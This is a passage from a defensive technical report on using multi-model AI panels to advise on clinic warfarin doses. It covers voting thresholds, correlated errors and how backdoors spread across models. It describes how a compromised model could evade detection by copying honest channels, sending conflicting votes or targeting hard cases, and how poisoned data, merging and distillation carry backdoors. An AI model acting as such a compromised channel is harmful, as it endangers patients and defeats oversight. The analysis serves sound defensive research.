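The attacker can hide even better by doing less harm. Suppose the compromised channel backs the wrong option in only half of the splits, or 9% of patients, and still agrees with the honest channels when both are wrong. It is then right for 90% of patients, the same as an honest channel, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the compromise. Yet the panel is right for only 90% of patients instead of 97.2%, which is no better than using one honest channel.

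This attacker has to know both the right answer and what the other channels will advise. But knowing which patients are difficult can be enough. Suppose each honest channel is always right about 800 of every 1,000 patients and has a 50% chance of being wrong about each of the other 200. A backdoor that gives the wrong answer for just those 200 would make the panel wrong about 150 of them on average, the same number as if it gave the wrong answer for all 1,000.

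When two channels must agree, an attacker who controls one can copy the honest one. The two then agree on every patient, and the wrong option goes through for 10% of patients, compared with 1% for two independent honest channels. Escalations fall from 18% to zero, so staff might think the tools have improved. A clinic should be as suspicious of unusually high agreement as of frequent disagreement.

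In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease noted that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal voters are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That may be true for generals considering a battle, but it isn't true for a patient's dose, because two honest channels can disagree even when one option is clearly dangerous.

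### Decisions with many possible answers

When a doctor is choosing among ten weekly doses, an honest channel that errs is less likely to support the attacker's choice, because there are more wrong doses it could name. Suppose one dose is right, honest errors fall evenly across the nine others, and the compromised channel always names the same wrong dose. Both honest channels are still right for 81% of patients, but when one of them errs, it names the attacker's dose only one time in nine. A wrong dose gets at least two of the three votes for about 2.3% of patients. For the remaining 16.7%, all three channels differ, so the case can go to the pharmacist.

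An attacker who sees the other answers first can undo this protection by repeating any wrong dose an honest channel has given. A wrong dose then wins for 19% of patients, the same share as with two options. Hiding each channel's answer until all have replied would help, though it wouldn't stop an attacker who can predict the honest channels' mistakes.

The harm also depends heavily on whether an answer needs more than half the votes or only more votes than any other. Papers on language models often call both rules majority voting, but the second is plurality voting. Suppose three honest channels recommend 30, 31 and 32 mg, and two compromised ones both recommend 72 mg. Under plurality voting, 72 mg wins with two votes out of five, even though the honest channels nearly agree. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls this the consistent minority effect. It also occurs with written answers, because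 honest models word the same advice differently, while an attacker can repeat one sentence exactly.

For a dose, the simplest remedy is to take the middle value, here 32 mg. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, explains that if most values are honest, the middle one falls within the range of the honest values. The attacker can therefore do no more harm than the worst honest recommendation would. For written answers, Sharma has another model sort each answer into correct, malicious or neither, and then counts the answers in each category, so identical wording no longer gives an advantage. But sorting answers reliably would require most of the information the vote was meant to provide, and an attacker could also target the sorting model.

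Sharma also uses voting to limit the harm from one poisoned document, in an assistant that stores notes from earlier sessions and reads them when it answers. The assistant finds the 20 most relevant notes and writes five answers, each based on a separate random draw of five of those notes. A single poisoned note has a 5 in 20 chance of being in each draw. If every draw that includes it produces a bad answer, at least three of the five answers will be bad 10.4% of the time. In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93 to 100% without the defence. The calculation can safely treat the draws as independent because the defender makes them at random, but it couldn't safely assume the same about errors made by different AI models.

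### How many channels a guarantee requires

According to Schneider, a system needs 2f + 1 channels to withstand f bad ones, however the bad ones behave, provided that something trustworthy counts the votes. The f + 1 good channels then always form a majority, so three channels can withstand one bad member and five can withstand two. If a faulty channel can only stop working and never gives a false answer, f + 1 channels are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

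The 2f + 1 guarantee assumes that all good channels receive the same input and produce the same correct output. It also assumes that each fault affects only one channel and that the adjudicator works correctly. AI models break the first assumption because even an honest model is sometimes wrong. This is why three channels, one of them compromised, are right only 81% of the time in the warfarin example, even though they meet the 2f + 1 requirement.

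One way to repair the guarantee is to count honest mistakes as faults. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) does this, on the grounds that reliable agents can't tell an honest error from a deliberate one. Five channels can withstand two faults on any one patient. If one channel is compromised, they can withstand only one honest mistake, and the 94.8% in the first table is the chance that the four honest channels make no more than one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a system chose the correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators, the most its method allows in theory, but that this depended on the quality of the honest agents' answers.

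The requirement rises to 3f + 1 if there is no trusted adjudicator and the members must agree among themselves, because a faulty member can send conflicting messages to the others. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, until Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

A hospital might have no central program to count votes. Instead, three software agents, in the prescribing system, the pharmacy and the blood-test service, each count the votes and act on the result. The prescribing agent votes to raise the dose, and the pharmacy agent votes to leave it unchanged. The compromised blood-test agent sends a "raise" vote to the prescribing agent and a "leave" vote to the pharmacy agent. Each honest agent then counts two votes to one for its own view, and the two act on opposite decisions.

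Comparing the votes they received doesn't help three agents. If the pharmacy agent reports that the blood-test agent said "leave", the prescribing agent can't tell which of the two is lying. With a fourth agent, each agent can pass on what it heard from the others and take the majority of the reports about each vote. The honest agents then have the same list of votes and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Accepting approximate agreement, such as doses within a few milligrams of each other, doesn't lower this minimum.

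Their method assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members can detect a missing message. If members can also sign messages in a way that nobody can forge, the extra members are unnecessary. Colleagues would catch an agent that signed both "raise" and "leave" as soon as they compared the two messages. Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper gives the requirement with signatures as 2f + 1. But signatures only ensure that members agree on what each one said, and the advice can still be wrong.

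For AI advisers, the choice between the two thresholds depends mostly on who counts the votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) justifies using 2f + 1 models by assuming that their errors are not adversarial. That assumption is unnecessary if a trusted program collects the answers, because 2f + 1 models are then enough even if f of them lie deliberately. A clinic where one sound program or one doctor sees every answer directly therefore needs three channels rather than four to withstand a bad one.

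Both thresholds take f as given, which is hard to justify when an attack can spread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the number of compromised agents can change while a system is running, for example when one agent infects another or an attacker corrupts a shared supplier.

### When one cause compromises several channels

Suppose each channel has a 5% chance of being compromised, and a tenth of that risk comes from causes that affect every channel at once, such as a shared router. The beta factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes in its handbook on risk assessment, splits each channel's risk into a shared part of 0.5% and a separate part of 4.5%.

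With three channels, an attacker gains a majority if the shared cause occurs, or if it doesn't and at least two channels are compromised separately. The chance of at least two separate compromises is

3 × 0.045² × 0.955 + 0.045³ = 0.0059,

so the total is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0059 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%. With five channels, at least three separate compromises have a chance of only 0.00085, and the total is about 0.6%.

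| Channels | Compromised majority, all risks separate | Compromised majority, a tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| Five | 0.12% | 0.58% |
| Seven | 0.02% | 0.51% |

Adding channels cannot bring the last column below 0.5%, because the shared cause compromises the new channels too. Requiring unanimity doesn't remove this floor either, because an attacker who controls every channel can make them all give the same wrong answer, and then no case reaches the pharmacist.

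The model is deliberately crude and includes only causes that compromise one channel or all of them. In a panel of three, causes that compromise only two channels can matter more. If the shared 0.5% of each channel's risk came from causes that always compromised two of the three, they would occur 0.75% of the time, and each would give the attacker a majority. The NRC uses a more detailed model for nuclear plants, in which it estimates separate rates for two, three or more components failing together from records of past failures.

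Even with those records, deciding which components share a cause of failure is hard. The NRC cites a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The two kinds of pump were meant to back each other up, but they had similar parts.

A clinic has no comparable failure records for AI models, so the one-tenth share is only an illustration. The arithmetic can still help the clinic decide what to spend money on. With five channels, halving the shared part of the risk would cut the chance of a compromised majority from 0.58% to 0.35%, whereas adding two more channels would cut it only to 0.51%.

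## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A second or third channel protects a patient only if, when one honest channel is wrong, the others are usually right. Knight and Leveson tested this for programs that students wrote from the same specification. Language models aren't built from a shared specification, but their developers train them with similar methods on much of the same public text. Researchers have since measured how much the errors of several hundred models overlap.

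### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so how often they agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard.

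Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time. When both models in a real pair were wrong, they matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the pairs matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. These matching errors are dangerous for a clinic that escalates disagreements, because two models that give the same wrong answer don't trigger an escalation.

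Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict a high match rate. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had higher match rates after they controlled for these features, so the models a clinic would most want on its panel tend to make the most similar mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A clinic that bought both would get little independent checking from the second.

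Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure called CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 78%, CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37. A score of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA does not. CAPA can also use the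 probability a model gives to each option, so two models that give a pair of options 51–49 and 49–51 count as nearly identical even though their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A language model used as a clinic's adjudicator could therefore favour a wrong dose that it would have recommended itself.

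### When a vote loses to the best model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

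Manrique and colleagues blame the shared errors for the vote's poor result. Unequal accuracy probably contributed too, because the weakest model was right only 57.7% of the time and its vote counted as much as the best model's. Chen tested all 455 three-model panels from a pool of 15 models and found a similar effect in most of them. On a hard benchmark, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member.

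The best single model is the wrong comparison for a clinic worried about tampering, because the clinic has to identify that model in advance and an attacker who compromises it controls every decision. In the Colombian test, the vote of 15 models was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the best model when nobody was attacking, but an attacker who controlled one of the 15 could change the result only where the vote was already close. A panel of three or four models of similar accuracy would probably offer some of this protection while losing less accuracy.

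### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent voters that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors overlap. To derive it, suppose that a panel has k models with the same error rate. Score each model 1 if it is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of that score. Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' scores, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always fail together. The variance of the panel's average score is then

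σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For n independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number of votes above about 2.6.

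The nine models together were right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap across four datasets. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority isn't clearly wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the model panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Panels of ten people did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

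All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them. On another 22 pairs, every model was wrong but their answers differed. A rule that escalated any disagreement would have escalated 681 pairs, including 22 of the 51 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 5,000 times, rather than once in 11.

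The effective number of votes measures information from honest models and doesn't tell a clinic how many channels an attacker must compromise. An attacker who controls one of nine models still has one vote in nine, even if the panel is worth only two independent votes. The correlation matters because it determines how often the honest models fail together. If two models are each wrong for a share p of patients, both are wrong for

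p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

In the warfarin example, where each model is wrong for 10% of patients and the correlation between their errors is 0.391, both models choose the wrong option for 4.5% of patients. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 1%. A unanimity rule would also let the wrong option through for 4.5% of patients if a compromised third channel always backed it.

### Repeated answers and numerical answers

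Asking one model several times is a poor substitute for asking several models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to questions about common misconceptions. They assumed that a model errs when a hidden score crosses a threshold, and they estimated the correlation between these scores for each pair of voters. The correlation between scores is generally higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

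For repeated answers from one model, the median hidden correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three repeats did almost no better than a single answer. For open models from different families, meaning separate series of related models, the average was about 0.6. Li and Hai also show that when such correlation is present, the error rate of a majority vote never falls to zero, however large the panel. If every model has accuracy a and each pair has hidden correlation r, the error rate approaches

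Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 90% and r = 0.59, this gives about 4.8%. An unlimited panel of such models would halve the error rate of a single one, whereas only five independent models would reduce it from 10% to 0.9%.

A dose is a number, so the direction of an error also matters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that estimated unknown quantities. On the main dataset, errors had a correlation of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. The models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same items, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of this.

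If three dosing models behaved in the same way, averaging their recommendations would reduce the typical error by about 15%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Taking the middle value wouldn't solve the problem, because uncompromised models that share a bias can all recommend too high a dose or all recommend too low a dose.

### Cases that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate is the share of cases that every model gets wrong. Finding it requires counting those cases directly, because correlations between pairs of models don't determine it. Chen did this with 67 models from 21 providers, using subsets of them for some tests.

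| Test | Cases every model got wrong | Co-failure rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics problems with open answers | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same kind | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) |
| GPQA, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

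For MATH-500, Chen compared the count with a statistical model in which one hidden factor, such as difficulty, affects all the AI models. When fitted to the average correlation between pairs, the statistical model predicted a co-failure rate of about 2.1%, less than half the actual rate. A version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two AI models but fell further short as Chen added more.

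Chen's explanation is that every model gets some questions wrong for the same reason, and that a correlation between pairs of models gives these questions too little weight. Suppose all of a clinic's dosing models learned the same outdated advice for 2% of patients, and each was independently wrong for 8% of the rest. The errors of any two models would have a correlation of only 0.19, about half the figure for the nine judges. But however many models the clinic added, all of them would be wrong for at least 2% of patients.

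These counts are small, and a few errors in the answer key could explain some of them, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. In the Colombian test, all 15 models got the same five questions wrong, and at least one of those questions referred to a document the models hadn't received. Chen's MATH-500 result is therefore good evidence that co-failures are more common than we would expect from the correlations, but weak evidence of how common they are.

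The two GPQA results come from the same science questions in different formats. When Chen removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and on some questions every model was wrong. A panel of five language models graded the free responses, which adds some uncertainty. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right. The zero for multiple-choice GPQA therefore offers little reassurance to a clinic that asks an open question such as "what weekly dose?"

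### A certificate from test cases

Chen uses the count to calculate a certificate, a statistical limit on how much any vote or router (which chooses one model's answer for each case) could gain over the best single model. On MATH-500, the best model was right 83.6% of the time and the co-failure rate set a ceiling of 94.8%, so the possible gain was 11.2 percentage points. To allow for the small sample, the certificate uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the co-failure rate. At a rate of 3.0%, the ceiling would be 97.0% and the gain at most 13.4 points. A buyer who needed a larger gain to justify a second model would have no reason to build the panel.

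To judge safety, a clinic instead needs the upper end of the interval, which shows how high the co-failure rate could be. If its channels are never all wrong about the same patient in a test on 100 past patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 patients without a joint failure, that limit falls to about 0.3%. The clinic must know the correct dose for every patient in the test, and the limit applies only to future patients who resemble them.

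### Models from different developers

Buying from several developers is the easiest way to vary a panel, but it reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The table lists their error correlations alongside those from other studies. The studies used different methods, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

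| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, medical questions | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |

The difference is largest on the medical questions, which is encouraging for a clinic, but the last row gives hidden correlations for only 12 models. Among the nine judges, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors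 of a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were more similar to those of a Google Gemma model than to those of a smaller Qwen model.

Gorbett and colleagues also explain why a lower correlation may make little practical difference. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of probe, same-family pairs had the lower rate, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest followed from how often each model was wrong on its own.

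Suppose two dosing models are each wrong for 10% of patients, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The formula for joint errors implies that they are both wrong for 4.2% of patients. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, and so does keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 8%. A clinic that accepts a much less accurate model for the sake of variety could therefore end up with more joint errors.

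### Choosing models for their differences

A clinic can do better by choosing models based on their measured errors. The method in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* starts with the most accurate model and adds others one at a time. Each time, it adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. It estimates this quantity, a form of mutual information, from test questions with known answers.

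On true-or-false versions of 4,183 medical exam questions, five models chosen in this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The selection included models from four developers, while ranking by accuracy picked four OpenAI models in a row. A simpler rule, which penalised any similarity between answers, added weak models too early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one run, so the panel of five improved on it only slightly.

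Chen found a somewhat larger benefit when accuracy was similar across the panel. Chen formed mixed panels of three from six models that were each right on 74 to 86.5% of questions, and compared them with three answers from the single best model. The mixed panels were more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average and came out ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

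Both methods require questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) developed a method that needs only samples of ordinary writing. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to compare the responses. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. They then shuffled the characters in each response and repeated the comparison to remove the effects of length and character frequency. The remaining similarity reflects how the models order and structure their text.

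This score predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.216 after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. They then scored all 501,942 possible five-model panels and selected the 200 most diverse. By majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equal accuracy, and gave slightly more right answers. The advantage disappeared when four of the five models had to agree, because the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were not right more often when they did answer.

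These experiments suggest that a clinic should shortlist models with similarly high accuracy, perhaps using the compression score to discard near-duplicates. It should then test the shortlisted models on the same past patients and choose the combination whose members are least often wrong together. It would need to repeat the test whenever a vendor updates a model. The gains in these experiments ranged from less than one percentage point to about three, so careful selection improves a panel but does not make its members independent.

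### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Once a panel is in use, nobody knows the correct answer to most of its cases. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. A clinic could ask each model separately whether a patient needs more than 35 mg of warfarin a week, and whether the patient needs 35 mg or less. If two models accept both claims, both must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows the right dose.

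The check can only establish a minimum number of joint errors. If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct answers. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the models' joint errors, depending on the dataset. It would probably find fewer among models that rarely contradict themselves, although a clinic may otherwise prefer those models.

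Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. When given a randomly chosen joint error and a randomly chosen correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64 to 66% of the time on new ones, where chance is 50%. The detector needs access to the models' internal activity, so a clinic couldn't use it on a model available only through a vendor's service. For an open model, it could help a pharmacist decide which unanimous recommendations to check first.

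### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

All these studies measured accidental mistakes, and a low overlap in those doesn't show that an attack will affect only one model. Suppose two companies build dosing assistants from the same open base model. One trains its assistant further on hospital records and the other on family doctors' records, so the two make different mistakes and perform well together in a clinic's test. If the base model contained a backdoor that survived the extra training, both assistants could still recommend the attacker's dose whenever the trigger appeared in a patient's notes.

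Conversely, two models can make similar accidental mistakes even when no attack on one would affect the other. For example, models that two companies train separately on similar public text may share mistakes, but a backdoor inserted into one company's weights would not appear in the other's.

To judge whether one attack could reach several channels, the clinic has to know which base weights, teacher models and training data each model descends from, and which sources and software the channels share. A larger test wouldn't answer this question, because it would show almost nothing about a trigger that none of the test patients had.

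## Which attacks on one model reach the others?

Competing companies often train on the same web pages, adapt the same open models and deliver answers through the same software. An attacker could use any of these to compromise several of a clinic's channels at once.

### Poisoned text that several companies collect

Most large language models learn from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents for larger models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

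Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

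Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor did not grow with the training dataset, which makes it more plausible that one set of documents could compromise several companies' models. If the number did grow, an attacker would have to plant far more text to reach the company with the most data. But the researchers trained their models by one method, whereas companies filter their text in different ways, and one may discard documents that another keeps. If each of three companies independently had a 50% chance of keeping the poisoned documents, all three models would learn the backdoor 12.5% of the time, and at least two would learn it half the time.

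The backdoors in these experiments were also simple, such as switching from English to German. A backdoor that raised the warfarin dose only for patients taking amiodarone might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though more training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Since each company does this later training differently, a backdoor might survive in one product and disappear from another, in which case the products would at least visibly disagree.

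Companies can also share the smaller collections of questions and answers that teach a model to follow instructions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a poisoned collection could give unrelated models the same hidden preference for a target. Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that visibly favoured the target. They then fine-tuned three other models on the remaining questions and answers and asked each for its favourite president, religion and so on.

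| Model | Named Ronald Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 96% | 12% |

Models trained on a clean version of the data never named Reagan or Catholicism, the attack's two targets. If the three models' answers were independent, a majority vote would choose Reagan about 73% of the time and Catholicism about 21% of the time. Using models from three developers would therefore be a weak defence against the Reagan attack and a fairly good one against the Catholicism attack. Neither filtering the data with a model given a full description of the attack nor rewriting every answer reliably stopped it.

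The attacker in this experiment had a large advantage because every example in the collection was poisoned. Success depended on the poisoned share, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack therefore suits somebody who publishes a whole dataset better than somebody who slips a few examples into one. The poison may also be easier to find than it first appeared. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up investigation found subtle traces of the preference in such data, which human readers and language models could often identify.

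### Different products built on one model

Brand names can make a panel look more varied than it is. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a congressional investigation into American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The investigators found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees that produced the report, found much of this use hard to track.

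The congressional report recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components. A clinic could use these lists to check whether two vendors' assistants are built on the same base model.

A backdoor in the shared base may survive the changes each vendor makes. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, classifying news articles, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. If two vendors' models each had a backdoor that worked 40% of the time, their assistants could give the same wrong dose in 0% to 40% of the cases that contained the trigger.

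A vendor who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested one method in 115 experiments on a Qwen model. They first installed a second backdoor, which erased the original about 56% of the time. They then trained the model to ignore the second backdoor's trigger, which removed almost all the remaining originals. When the model started with two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Ordinary fine-tuning includes neither step, so these figures don't predict how often it would remove a backdoor by accident.

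Vendors also merge models, combining the weights of several into one. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, found that an ordinary backdoor disappeared when they merged the compromised model with two clean ones, but a backdoor designed for merging usually survived. Testing each model before merging is not always enough. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which several models look harmless separately but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker must control all the models being merged.

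A third kind of reuse is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass to students, because their triggers are so rare that they almost never appear in the training material. The researchers then built triggers from common words, and those backdoors passed to students much more often. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tried a similar design with both forms of distillation.

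| Study | Backdoor and form of reuse | How often the backdoor worked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Ordinary, after merging | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Designed to survive merging | 92–100% |
| De Muri and colleagues | Ordinary, student copied probabilities | Below 6% |
| De Muri and colleagues | Designed to survive, student copied probabilities | Up to about 60% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Designed to survive, student copied probabilities on everyday questions | 19–85.5% |
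| Mansurov and colleagues | Designed to survive, student copied written answers to the same questions | 0–3% |

The last two rows matter for models that imitate a competitor's product, since an outsider can usually collect its written answers but not its full probabilities. According to Smalley, the congressional report cites findings by federal investigators that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models. A Chinese model could therefore have been trained on the answers of an American model on the same panel. The results from Mansurov and colleagues suggest that few backdoors would pass between them this way.

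That reassurance fails if an attacker can also put the trigger into the questions that the developer sends to the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding the trigger to 150 of 3,000 questions. When the trigger came at the end of a question, a small Qwen student that saw only written answers learned the backdoor and obeyed the trigger 62% of the time. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor without a compromised teacher. They obeyed the trigger 87 to 93% of the time after training on the same questions with human-written answers and 150 poisoned examples.

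A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a question, but students trained with it only at the end responded only when it was there. If a panel included both models, a trigger placed elsewhere might affect only the teacher and cause a disagreement. This also makes testing harder, because a trigger that does nothing in one position may work in another.

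### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when both models had the same base, but not when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

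Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can spread in the same way. Their teacher model answered in French if a question contained a woman's name. They trained a student model with the same base on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of questions with women's names and for none with men's names. It was trained to match the teacher's output probabilities, which worked better than training on the sampled text in several of their experiments.

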